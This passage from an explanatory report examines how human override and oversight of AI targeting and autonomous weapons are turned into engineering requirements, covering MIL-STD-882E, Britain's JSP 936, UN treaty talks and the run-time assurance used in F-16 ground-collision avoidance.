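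The office that would oversee all of this testing may be about to shrink. Under the directive, the director of operational test and evaluation oversees the standards for realistic tests, approves test plans for major weapons and judges whether the results meet the standards. The director also decides which data weapons programmes must collect after fielding. The Senate text would make the office responsible for ensuring that weapons function as anticipated against adaptive adversaries. Yet the Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2027 would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. Other parts of the department also run tests, so testing would continue, but the cut would weaken the office that checks those tests under operational conditions, where an overloaded crew is most likely to expose a fault.

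Neither the cut nor the Senate's rules had become law by mid-November. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a law firm's briefing of 17 November, reports that a stopgap act was keeping the department at 2026 funding levels until 11 December. The House passed its own version of the defence bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. That version requires updates to the Pentagon's policy on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. In the Senate, a motion to move towards debate on the committee's bill won 50 votes to 46 on 14 July, short of the 60 it needed, and the full chamber has not taken up the bill since.

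Committee staff from both chambers are negotiating a compromise, which Congress could still pass before the newly elected members take their seats. Defense Daily's *Kaine* reports that Senator Tim Kaine, who sits on the Senate committee, expects the defence bill and the spending bill to "get resolved at the same time". If Congress does not pass a compromise, both versions of the defence bill expire on 3 January 2027 and work starts again under a Democratic majority. Reed, who co-wrote most of the language on autonomous weapons, is in line to chair the Senate committee.

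## How engineering standards turn the requirements into tests

Testers can't check a system for "appropriate levels of human judgment" until someone turns the phrase into a requirement that the system can fail. Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021), in *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, took a first step for the US Office of Naval Research. They collected 565 possible sources of risk from hundreds of documents by supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons, and phrased each as a question. A question about whether the operator can stop the system then becomes "the system shall allow the operator to stop it", a "shall statement" of the kind contracts use to express obligations.

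That is still too vague, because a system that took ten minutes to stop would comply. A testable clause might say that an operator handling three strikes at once shall be able to abort any of them within 45 seconds of a civilian vehicle arriving, in at least 95% of trials. The busy operator in the invented bus example, who needed 55 seconds, would miss that limit. Engineering standards rarely supply such numbers. They mainly determine how thoroughly a contractor must examine the software and who must accept the remaining risk.

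### How the US standard ranks software

Directive 3000.09 refers designers to Military Standard 882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012). Engineers who follow it list a system's hazards and rate each one by the severity and probability of the accident it could cause. An accident that could kill anyone is "catastrophic", the highest of four severity levels, so one death gets the same rating as a hundred. The severity and probability ratings together give a risk level of high, serious, medium or low.

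This method does not suit software well. Engineers can estimate how often a valve will fail from the record of similar valves, but most programs are written for one purpose and have no such record. For software, the standard therefore combines severity with how much control the software has to give a criticality index, on which 1 requires the most work.

| Control category | Role of the software | Index if an error could kill | Index if it could cause permanent partial disability |
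|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware, with no possibility of safe detection and intervention | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls such hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms, or displays information that an operator must act on immediately | 1 | 2 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards | 2 | 3 |
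| 4. Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but no operator action is necessary to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls hazardous hardware nor provides safety-significant information | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, the programme must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. Index 2 omits the code analysis, and index 3 also omits the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires no analysis or testing.

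A programme that skips some of this work can still go ahead. At index 1, the programme manager must record the software's contribution to risk as high, then either pay for the missing work or seek formal acceptance of a high risk. A user representative must agree before anyone accepts a high or serious risk.

### One program, classified twice

If software labels a bus as an enemy tank and recommends a strike, the error could kill people, so its severity is catastrophic wherever the software runs.

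An officer at a headquarters has an hour to decide and can watch live video from another drone. A second analyst checks intercepted radio signals, and a separate database blocks strikes on protected sites. The software informs a critical decision, but several independent safeguards could catch the error, so the software falls in category 3, with an index of 2.

At a forward post under attack, the operator sees only the software's display and has ten seconds to fire or hold. The index is now 1 because this situation best fits category 2, which includes displays that require immediate action and whose failure would allow an accident.

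| | Headquarters: an hour and separate checks | Forward post: ten seconds and one screen |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Catastrophic | Catastrophic |
| Control category | 3 | 2 |
| Criticality index | 2 | 1 |
| Analysis owed | Requirements, architecture, design | Requirements, architecture, design, code |
| Testing owed | In-depth safety-specific testing | In-depth safety-specific testing |
| Risk recorded if the work is incomplete | Serious | High |

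For software without a usable override, the standard adds one task, analysis of the code, but describes the testing in the same words as for software with one. The code analysis may reveal little about machine-learning software, because a reviewer cannot read its calculations like ordinary instructions. The standard contains no guidance on machine learning.

It is strict in one respect, though. When an error could kill, categories 1 and 2 both lead to index 1, so a contractor gains nothing by claiming that a hurried operator could step in. The definition of category 2 even assumes that the time available "does not exceed the time required" for an adequate response. Read literally, this means the operator has just enough time at best.

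A contractor would gain more by claiming that purely advisory software is "influential", because category 4 would lower the index to 3. The standard's definitions weaken this claim, because category 4 covers "safety-related" information, and the standard uses that term for accidents with minor consequences. But the matrix has an entry for category 4 with catastrophic severity, so the claim might still succeed.

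The right category can also change while the software stays the same. If the headquarters starts receiving hundreds of recommendations a day, the officer may have two minutes for each and stop watching the video. The standard calls for programmes to consider changes in users and missions after fielding, but someone would have to recognise a heavier workload as a change that affects safety.

### Why an override ranks low as a remedy

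The standard also ranks the ways to reduce a risk, from most to least effective. Designers should first try to eliminate the hazard, then change the design so that accidents are rarer or milder. The next options are engineered features that interrupt an accident, then warning devices, and finally signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. For hazards that could kill, programmes should avoid relying on the last group alone.

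For target recommendation, this ranking places limits on the software above uncertainty displays. An engineered feature could stop the software from proposing any target in a protected area, much as run-time assurance enforces limits on aircraft. An uncertainty display is closer to a warning device, since it helps only if somebody notices it and responds. Telling operators to beware of automation bias ranks last. The ranking leaves designers plenty of freedom, and *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) notes that the standard does little to define specific measures for each level of risk.

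An optional appendix gives more credit to human intervention. It rates a software defect by how many "independent functioning interlocks or human actions" remain to prevent a deadly accident. The risk is serious if one remains, medium if two remain and low if three remain. An interlock is a device that physically or electronically prevents a dangerous action. A human action counts as much as an interlock, however busy the person is. An analyst, a planner and a commander might therefore appear to reduce the risk to low, even if all three rely on the same wrong label. The word "independent" should rule this out, but it is unclear whether it applies to the human actions.

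The main text requires programmes to validate the effectiveness of every measure they choose, so a programme that relies on an override has to produce evidence that the override works. However, that evidence can come from analysis or inspection instead of a trial with a crew.

### Whether a wrong target is a mishap

The standard applies to "mishaps", which it defines as events that result in *unintentional* death, injury or damage. The crew that hit the bus meant to hit that vehicle. The standard also defines a hazard in terms of an "unplanned event", and a strike is planned. It extends "mishap" to planned events only for environmental damage, which suggests that the omission of other planned harm was deliberate.

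On the other hand, "unintentional" can describe the result as well as the act, and nobody intended to kill bus passengers. This reading fits the directive better, since the directive's purpose is to reduce unintended engagements. Otherwise, the standard would oddly cover a missile that explodes in its launcher but not one that faulty software sends to a bus.

The Pentagon amended the standard in September 2023 to address part of this problem. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) lists the changes. A new definition of civilian harm covers casualties and damage to civilian objects from military operations, whether or not the harm is intentional. Under the amended standard, programmes should identify civilian-harm requirements, write them into specifications and pass them on to subcontractors. The plan behind the amendment called for safety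 reviews to consider features such as a pre-planned abort after launch, which is a form of override.

The amendment gives contractors clearer grounds to consider the bus passengers. But Hales lists no change to the definition of a mishap or to the software tables, so contractors can still dispute how a wrong recommendation should affect the criticality index. The amendment also doesn't give them clearer grounds to consider the crew of a friendly military aircraft, who are not civilians.

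The amended text appears to be the latest version. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), lists it as active and most current, and the Department of the Air Force (2026) still cited 882E in a safety supplement dated 1 May. A Pentagon working group considered 31 outside standards as replacements and found none adequate. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, report that the group also identified 62 gaps in the present text. If the Pentagon chose to keep the standard, the Air Force would publish edition F and then plan edition G, but there is no public sign of either.

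### Britain's rules for dependable AI

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (Joint Service Publication 936, 2024) covers much of what the US directive leaves out. It applies to object-recognition software for surveillance and to decision-support tools that develop courses of action, whether or not they are part of a weapon. It uses "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for recommended ones.

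For every agreed context of use, teams must explain where people are involved and who is accountable. They must also analyse which functions people and AI perform in each mode, to ensure that people remain in control of the system's effects. If the context changes, teams must re-examine how people exercise control. Moving the target-recommendation software from the headquarters to the forward post would therefore require a new review, even if nobody altered the program. But the publication sets no time limit or success rate for an intervention.

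It covers limits in more detail. Teams must define an "operational design domain", the conditions they designed the AI for, and limit the AI's behaviour. These limits may concern place, time or function. While the system is in use, someone must monitor whether the surroundings still match the domain.

Teams must also demonstrate that the AI behaves safely when it receives inputs from outside the domain. If enemy action could push the AI outside the domain, they must consider carefully how it should fail, including whether it should "fail safe" or "fail operational" (keep working in some form). The designers of a ship's gun face the same choice. The publication does not specify which option to use.

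The rules on advice to users are weaker. They recommend but do not require that models provide measures of uncertainty that the people concerned can understand, and that teams identify other sources of information when AI advises an operator. Both recommendations go further than the US directive, but the first does not require anyone to check that the measures are calibrated.

The higher an AI project's ethical risk, the more senior the person who approves it. The armed service or other organisation concerned can usually approve minor and moderate risks, while major ones need department-level oversight. Severe and critical risks go to the second permanent under secretary, one of the ministry's top civil servants, or in exceptional cases to ministers. When developers hand a system over for operational use, the receiving organisation's senior officer for responsible AI must understand and accept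 the risk. If a system in use behaves outside acceptable bounds, its users must withdraw it until the appropriate authority has reviewed it.

Teams rate the risk that would remain if the controls were "in place and working as intended", so a team that counts the operator's override as a control can assume that it works. That assumption lowers the rating and may send the decision to a more junior official. The US standard has a similar weakness, because a contractor can claim category 3 by citing safeguards that busy staff no longer use.

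Britain has not fully put these rules into practice. The publication's cover note calls it in many ways an "aiming point", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that the Defence AI Centre has since published a handbook for practitioners, but *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) still describes practical challenges in applying the rules. The ministry promised a review at least every two years, so one was due by November 2026. No newer edition appears to be public.

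### From analysis to trials with users

Engineers can look for ways an override could fail before they build anything. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) describes a method for doing this. Engineers draw the decision cycles of the person and the machine side by side, mark each point where information passes between them, and ask how that exchange could go wrong.

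Their example is imaginary software that advises air traffic controllers on the order of landings. It was inspired by a December 2023 incident in which an overloaded controller missed an earlier chance to land an aircraft with a fuel emergency. The software might change its recommendation so often that the controller cannot follow it, or offer one that takes too long to understand. The controller might then ignore the software altogether, or accept its advice without understanding it.

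The same failures could occur when a system recommends targets, and engineers can measure them, for example by counting how often the advice changes in a minute or timing how long a user takes to understand it. Larwood and colleagues illustrate the method but do not test whether it finds more faults than existing methods.

Trials then have to show whether people cope in practice. The Pentagon divides these into developmental tests, which mainly check a system against its specification, and operational tests, in which typical users operate it under realistic conditions. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers developmental tests.

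The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), sets procedures for operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Its title does not limit it to weapons, so it could apply to decision-support software that Directive 3000.09 does not cover. It took effect on 9 December 2024, and there is no public sign that the Pentagon has replaced it. The office that issued it faces the proposed budget cut.

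Test procedures can't make up for missing test methods. The Pentagon's developmental test office acknowledges in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that many AI components have become difficult to test comprehensively and that the necessary tools are still emerging.

### What remains hard to specify

The US standard's risk matrix can be used to set a threshold for an override. Suppose that 15 out of every 100 "enemy tank" labels are wrong, and that every error an operator misses kills someone. In the standard's example figures, a deadly accident with a probability below one in 1,000 counts as "remote", which lowers the risk from high to serious. To bring the probability below that level from 150 in 1,000, operators would have to catch more than 149 of every 150 errors, or about 99.3%. This calculation counts accidents per recommendation. Programmes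 may choose another unit, such as years of service, which would change the required share.

Proving such a figure takes many trials. If operators caught only 95% of errors, they would have just under a 5% chance of catching 59 in a row (0.95^59). Testers who want to show with 95% confidence that operators do better than that therefore need 59 trials without a miss. For 99.3%, they need about 450. The trials must also include realistic workloads and plenty of correct recommendations, because an operator who rejected everything would catch every error. A usable threshold therefore needs at least two numbers, the share of bad strikes that operators stop and the share of legitimate strikes they stop by mistake.

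Calibration is easier to measure in calm conditions, although even a perfectly calibrated system would usually get between 72 and 88 right out of 100 outputs marked 80%. Calibration under enemy interference is harder to specify. Testers can try known decoys and forms of jamming, but a contract cannot list those that nobody has thought of. The British publication's requirements cover only inputs that teams can reasonably expect.

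A contract could instead require the software to stop showing its confidence figure when conditions move outside the tested domain. Larwood and colleagues suggest a similar warning near the edge of the domain, but caution that software may have difficulty detecting that edge. They describe how to validate such domains as an open research question, and note that AI systems routinely lack any method for quantifying uncertainty.

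After a model is updated, engineers have to decide how much testing to repeat. The British rules require tests of both old and new behaviour, because a model that learns from new data can lose earlier abilities. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) proposes organising the evidence around explicit claims about a system and maintaining that evidence throughout the system's use. Engineers could then renew the evidence for the claims affected by an update. With machine learning, however, it is hard to predict which claims an update will affect.

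Engineers can rerun automated tests on recorded data after every update, but running 450 trials with operators every month would be impractical. Skipping those trials is risky, though, because operators adapt to a particular model's errors. If the old version mistook buses for tanks in dust, experienced operators would know to double-check its identifications in those conditions. A new version might make fewer mistakes overall but make them in snow, where operators haven't learned to double-check.

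## The UN text on autonomous weapons: limits on targets, time, area and number

Engineering standards mostly leave each programme to decide what limits its system needs. At the United Nations, governments have discussed for more than a decade whether international rules should specify those limits for weapons. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) adopted a final report on 4 September 2026. The report contains elements for an "instrument", a deliberately neutral word that could mean a treaty or a political declaration. The report is not binding, but the group works by consensus, so its adoption means that no party blocked it.

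### What the text asks of designers

Under the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an official draft of 18 December 2025, states should restrict the scale of an operation, including "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements" that a weapon can undertake by itself. They should keep the weapon within a "defined perimeter" and use it only against military objects. The weapon must not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention.

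The draft also calls for weapons that people can deactivate "in a timely manner" and/or that can destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves. Because of the "and/or", a weapon would comply if it had an override, such as a radio abort command, or if it had none but destroyed itself when its time ran out. The draft does not define "timely" or give figures for area or duration.

The draft's only provision on interfaces is that they be "understandable". It also calls for measures against automation bias but does not require an uncertainty display. Later drafts went somewhat further by requiring weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version contains none of these four terms and no longer refers to design and development. Human Rights Watch names Russia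 and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the text.

The final report keeps a requirement for "control and human judgment", with measures to put it into practice. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised the report for delegates in September.

### Disputes in the final week

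States were still disputing the limit on the number of engagements at the last session. A transcript of that session, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), shows that the chair's suggested wording omitted the limit and that Nigeria, Norway and the ICRC asked for it to be restored. Norway accepted that "scale of operation" already covered the number of engagements, but wanted the guidance to be as concrete as possible. It described the limit as a practical way to make a weapon stop after a set number of attacks until someone reauthorises it.

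It is unclear from the debate whether the limit on number returned as a separate item. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair presented a revised draft on 3 September and said that one paragraph essentially followed the group's 2023 report. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* summarises that report as calling for limits on target types, duration and scope, and does not mention a limit on number.

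States also disagreed about whether the measures were compulsory. Israel regarded them as practical tools for use "where appropriate", and Canada did not consider them existing obligations or think that all of them had to be applied together. Pakistan objected to letting states pick and choose among them. The ICRC argued that every autonomous weapon needs all of them, although the details will vary.

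The dispute most relevant to overrides began with an Irish proposal that people must retain the capacity to give effect to their judgment throughout a weapon's operation. Singapore replied that this was impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and nobody could intervene meaningfully. The objection is fair for a gun like Phalanx but much weaker for a weapon that searches for half an hour. Norway answered that the proposal did not require constant control, only that people be able to apply a fresh judgment to the weapon when the law requires one. Pakistan added that care differs from capacity, since a commander can act diligently and still be unable to stop the weapon.

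### One munition and its limits

The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition that circles an area in search of radars. Aurel Sari, a law professor, describes how it works in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). A crew can launch it without knowing where any target is. It compares the signals it picks up with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars and attacks if it finds a match, but aborts if the radar stops transmitting. People compile the library and set the confidence level required for a match, while the weapon finds the individual radar.

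According to a UN transcript of 4 September, the chair put on record that the UN definition of autonomous weapons covers a system that chooses its own targets within a class, but not one sent against a particular formation that its users have identified.

Suppose that a commander launches six similar munitions with the following limits. All the settings are invented.

| Limit | Setting | How it could fail |
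|---|---|---|
| Target type | Two models of air-defence radar | Friendly troops use or capture the same model |
| Area | A box 10 km by 10 km, except within 2 km of an airport | False satellite-navigation signals lead a munition outside the box |
| Duration | 40 minutes over the box | Civilians move next to a radar during that time |
| Number | Two attacks, then a new authorisation | Munitions that cannot communicate lose count |
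| Deactivation | Abort by radio, and self-neutralisation after 40 minutes | Jamming blocks the abort command |

The limit on number has no effect on a single munition, which can attack only once. It matters for the group of six, but if jamming cuts them off from one another, all six might attack despite it. A safer design would arm two and prevent the other four from attacking until the operator releases them.

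These limits reduce the opportunities for error, though they don't make the matching more accurate. Suppose the box contains ten radars that are not targets, a munition checks each one every five minutes, and each check has a one in 1,000 chance of producing a false match. In 40 minutes the munition makes 80 checks, with about an 8% chance of at least one false match. In six hours it makes 720 checks, and the chance rises to 51%. If the box were twice as long and twice as wide, with the same density of radars, the chance in 40 minutes would be 27%.

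This calculation assumes that the checks are independent, which they often won't be. If a friendly radar has the same signature as an enemy one, the munition could identify it as a target on the first check. Shortening the mission would then help very little, and the commander would have to change the area or the target list.

Lawyers disagree about how much of the legal judgment a commander can make before launch. As Sari describes the ICRC's view, users must be satisfied, when they activate a weapon, that every strike it could make will be lawful, across the whole area and period. Tight limits make that judgment realistic. Sari objects that the duty to verify a target concerns the specific object attacked, which the weapon has not yet found at activation. Knowing that rocket launchers are lawful targets does not establish that the object a sensor has detected is a rocket launcher.

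Sari therefore sees three ways to handle the legal checks that remain after launch. The weapon can return control to a person, carry out the checks itself, or break off any attack that would require a judgment it cannot make. The first option is unavailable when the communications link to that person is jammed.

### When jamming cuts the link

Suppose the enemy jams the link 12 minutes into the mission. Eight minutes later, fleeing families park beside one of the radars. An operator who learned of this could no longer call off the attack, and the munition, which senses only radar signals, would not detect the families.

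If the munition ends its mission by default when it loses the link, the families are safe from it. This is the main humanitarian argument for that design, because without the link nobody can correct the commander's earlier judgment when circumstances change. Norway pointed to the legal duty of constant care, which requires reassessment when they do. The military argument is that friendly troops can enter the area without fearing a weapon that nobody can recall.

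The disadvantage is that an enemy could stop the whole attack with just a jammer. Forces that operate air-defence radars are also likely to have jammers, and aircraft following the munitions could fly into range of radars that are still working. Jaura (2026), in *When Machines Decide Who Dies*, notes that drones that can continue towards their targets without contact are useful when the enemy disrupts electronic control. A commander might therefore prefer a munition that continues within limits approved before launch.

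Continuing the attack can also have humanitarian advantages. A munition that breaks off has to come down somewhere, and striking an isolated radar may be less dangerous than crashing with a live warhead near a village. If jamming defeats the munitions, the commander may also turn to a less precise weapon. But this second argument depends on what the commander would do next, and continuing the attack would still endanger the families beside the radar.

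Under the December draft, the munition could satisfy the deactivation clause either by ending its mission when it loses the link or by continuing until its timer neutralises it. Directive 3000.09 also allows both designs, because it requires a weapon to stop or consult its operator only when it cannot keep within its time, area and other limits. Türkiye stated for the record that the UN text does not rule out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person has already authorised.

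One compromise would tie the remaining time to the last human check. After losing the link, the munition might continue for five minutes, and only against radars that the operator had already confirmed. In the example, it would stop at minute 17, before the families arrived. An enemy could still defeat the munition by jamming the link for longer than five minutes, and families who arrived at minute 14 would still be in danger. That risk may be acceptable at a remote radar site, but it is much harder to accept when the munition is searching for trucks on a road that civilians also use.

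### Positions on a treaty

The ICRC wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts the rest. In its view, the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon could target people without a significant risk of violations, including against wounded or surrendering soldiers.

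It would also limit autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. A military radar is much less likely to become a protected object than a civilian bus carrying soldiers, which may be a lawful target for an hour and then return to civilian use. The invented munition would comply with this restriction. The chair's earlier drafts contained the restriction, but it was gone by August.

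States that favour a treaty argue that the law of war developed when only humans judged whether a target was military and whether the harm to civilians would be excessive. They also argue that common rules would prevent each country from adopting its own. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026) records both arguments. Austria, one of the leading supporters, warned that differing national interpretations could undermine the law. By September, 76 states supported negotiations, including 70 parties to the convention, a majority of its members.

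Opponents reply that the law of war already applies in full. Russia told delegates that it saw no convincing case for preventive restrictions and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. It considers human control important but would let each state decide what form it takes. Israel said people can exercise judgment through design, operational parameters and mission planning, without supervising the weapon continuously. The United States also considers existing law sufficient, according to The Straits Times' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*.

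Neither side's argument establishes how strict a weapon's limits should be. Existing law requires commanders to take precautions but sets no maximum search time, and the proposed text contains no figures either. A treaty could still make such limits compulsory, which would give other states grounds to ask what they were.

### The November 2026 conference

The convention's parties met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do with the expert group's work. NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) reports that seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed negotiating a binding agreement. According to Head Topics' *UN states agree to develop rules on lethal autonomous weapons*, about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Some formal meetings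 were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure.

The talks ended on 21 November with a compromise. States will spend two more years developing an instrument, and the expert group will recommend whether it should be binding. The conference president, Julien Thoni, said the parties agreed on the word "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate" (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*).

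A News reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC called the result a missed opportunity. Because the process still requires consensus, the states that blocked a negotiating mandate can also block a treaty in 2028. Supporters could draft a treaty outside this process, but it would not bind states that refused to join.

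### Software that only advises

The UN text covers weapons that identify, select and engage targets without an operator's intervention, so it excludes a headquarters program that only recommends targets. Its scope differs from that of Directive 3000.09, which depends on what a weapon's users intend. The UN chair put on record that the group's definition depends on what a system is capable of doing, and that the group had not adopted proposals based on its intended purpose. A drone that can select and attack targets by itself would therefore fall under the UN definition even if its operators normally approved each strike.

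Existing law still applies to people who use advisory software. Sari divides the duty to verify a target into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the target is lawful, and confirming that the object about to be struck is the right one. With decision-support software, a person can complete all four before anyone fires. But an officer who sees only the label "enemy tank" has little basis for assessing reliability, and the law does not require a confidence figure or a separate source.

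Armed forces could also borrow the limits themselves. A program might search only a named district, delete recommendations that are more than an hour old, and stop after 20 approved targets until a commander reauthorises it. This last limit would apply Norway's idea to a target list.

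## Limits enforced by software: automatic ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

A limit on place, time or target needs something to enforce it when people are too busy to watch. One of the best-tested examples is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), a program that has flown on the American F-16 since 2014. Just before the aircraft would hit the ground, it takes control from the pilot, flies the aircraft clear and hands control back. Its designers wrote precise rules for when it may act and how a pilot can overrule it. The US Air Force has tested those rules for years in service, though the system neither selects targets nor advises anyone.

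The system guards against accidents in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, often after losing consciousness or becoming disoriented. The Air Force Research Laboratory's summary, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to such accidents. Warnings had not solved the problem. Whitcomb, Processor and colleagues (2011) argued in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* that any further large cut in accident rates would require systems that also take control and fly the aircraft out of danger.

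*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how a student F-16 pilot passed out over Arizona in May 2016 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity (9 g). The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice told the student to pull up, and the instructor shouted the same order by radio from another aircraft, but neither could help an unconscious pilot. The automatic ground-collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) rolled the aircraft level and pulled it up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

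### Acting at the last moment

Skoog, who managed the project for NASA, describes how the software works in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*. The software reads position, speed and attitude from the aircraft's existing sensors. It then simulates an escape from that state: a short delay, a roll to wings level, a 5-g pull and a climb. Next it scans a digital map of the terrain ahead and keeps the highest point in each band of distance to build a simple profile of the ground.

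The software compares the escape path with this profile and adds buffers for errors. It does nothing while the escape would still clear the ground. When the predicted path meets the buffered terrain, the autopilot flies the manoeuvre the software has just simulated and releases the controls once the aircraft is clear.

The software checks whether an escape maneuver would hit the ground. It does not interfere as long as a pull-up would still work, even if the aircraft is heading straight at a mountain, as it often is in an attack dive.

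The designers had to find out how late an automatic recovery should start to avoid annoying pilots. In a 1995 study, pilots dived at the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they reached their own comfort threshold. Hobbs and colleagues explain that the researchers compared the timing of each pull-up with the last possible moment, when the aircraft would just scrape the ground. They settled on 1.5 seconds before that moment. An alert pilot would already have pulled up by then, so an automatic recovery that starts later should not be annoying. Time suits this purpose better than height because an aircraft covers about 230 metres in 1.5 seconds at 300 knots and 460 metres at 600.

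### Priorities and the pilot's override

Skoog lists the design criteria in order of priority, and preventing collisions comes last. Hobbs and colleagues give the requirements that follow from each.

| Priority | Examples of requirements |
|---|---|
| 1. Do no harm | No recovery if a supporting subsystem has failed, during aerial refuelling, or when the aircraft is too slow; the pilot can interrupt a recovery |
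| 2. Do not impede the pilot | No recovery during landing; the pilot can choose the level of protection or turn the system off |
| 3. Prevent collisions | Recover when the predicted escape path meets the terrain and its buffers; stop as soon as the aircraft will clear it |

The order reflects how people use a collision-avoidance system. Pilots can turn Auto GCAS off, which removes its protection against crashes, and one pilot told researchers that a single false "fly-up" would probably lead others to do so.

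The pilot can also start a recovery manually when disoriented, or select a "min" mode with smaller buffers for very low flying. This mode causes fewer unwanted fly-ups but provides less protection.

NLR, the Netherlands Aerospace Centre, reports that an early test team let the pilot override the collision-avoidance system at all times because pilots insisted on final authority. It says that extensive testing and talks with F-22 test pilots "changed that attitude". A likely reason is that a disoriented pilot may push the stick the wrong way, the error the system exists to correct. Space Daily's *NASA Supported Collision Avoidance System Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* describes the later system as locking the pilot's controls during a recovery, yet the requirements let the pilot interrupt. Both can be true if the software ignores ordinary stick movements but obeys a separate switch. An unconscious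 pilot could not press such a switch, and a confused one would be less likely to press it by accident than to move the stick.

### The general method

Auto GCAS is an example of run-time assurance, a method for limiting a controller that engineers cannot fully verify. This untrusted "primary" controller may be a human pilot or a neural network. A monitor tracks the state of the system, and a simpler backup controller can provide a safe response. A switching rule determines which controller's commands reach the machine.

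To state the rule, let A be the set of allowed states, such as every combination of position and speed in which a car has not hit a wall. Being in A is not enough. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has hit nothing yet, but it cannot stop in time. The safe set S is therefore smaller: it contains the states from which the backup controller can keep the system in A from then on. Let x be the present state, u the command that the primary controller wants, and F(x, u) the state to which that command would lead at the next step. Then:

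- If F(x, u) is in S, carry out u.
- Otherwise, carry out the backup command.

A system that starts in S never leaves it. Either the monitor has confirmed that the next state is in S, or the backup is in control, and the backup keeps the system in S by definition. The proof doesn't depend on how the primary controller chose u.

In an example with invented figures, a car drives at a wall at a steady 20 metres per second. Its backup is to brake at 8 m/s², so it needs 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. The monitor checks every half-second, and the car covers 10 metres between checks.

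| Distance to wall now | Distance after another half-second | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 40 m | 25 m | Driver keeps control |
| 40 m | 30 m | 25 m | Driver keeps control |
| 30 m | 20 m | 25 m | Backup brakes now |

The car stops 5 metres from the wall. If the monitor had waited for one more check, the car would have hit the wall at about 32 km/h.

The proof holds only if the model is right. On a wet road where the brakes manage 5 m/s², the car needs 40 metres to stop, but the monitor still does not intervene until 30 metres, and the car hits the wall at 36 km/h. If the designer assumed that roads were always wet, the backup would brake at 40 metres, just in time on a wet road but 10 metres earlier than necessary on a dry one. A driver who found this irritating might disconnect it. Auto GCAS's two modes offer pilots the same choice between a wider safety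 margin and fewer unnecessary interventions.

The method is attractive for machine learning because engineers can replace the primary controller without verifying the limit again. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls run-time assurance the most likely near-term path to certifying advanced control systems, until engineers can prove the properties of neural networks directly. The paper also notes that Auto GCAS contains no machine learning.

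Limits can also conflict. If an aircraft is about to hit the ground and about to cross a forbidden boundary, a modular system may avoid the ground first and cross the boundary. Designers have to rank the limits in advance or build a single, more expensive monitor that considers them together.

### The record in service

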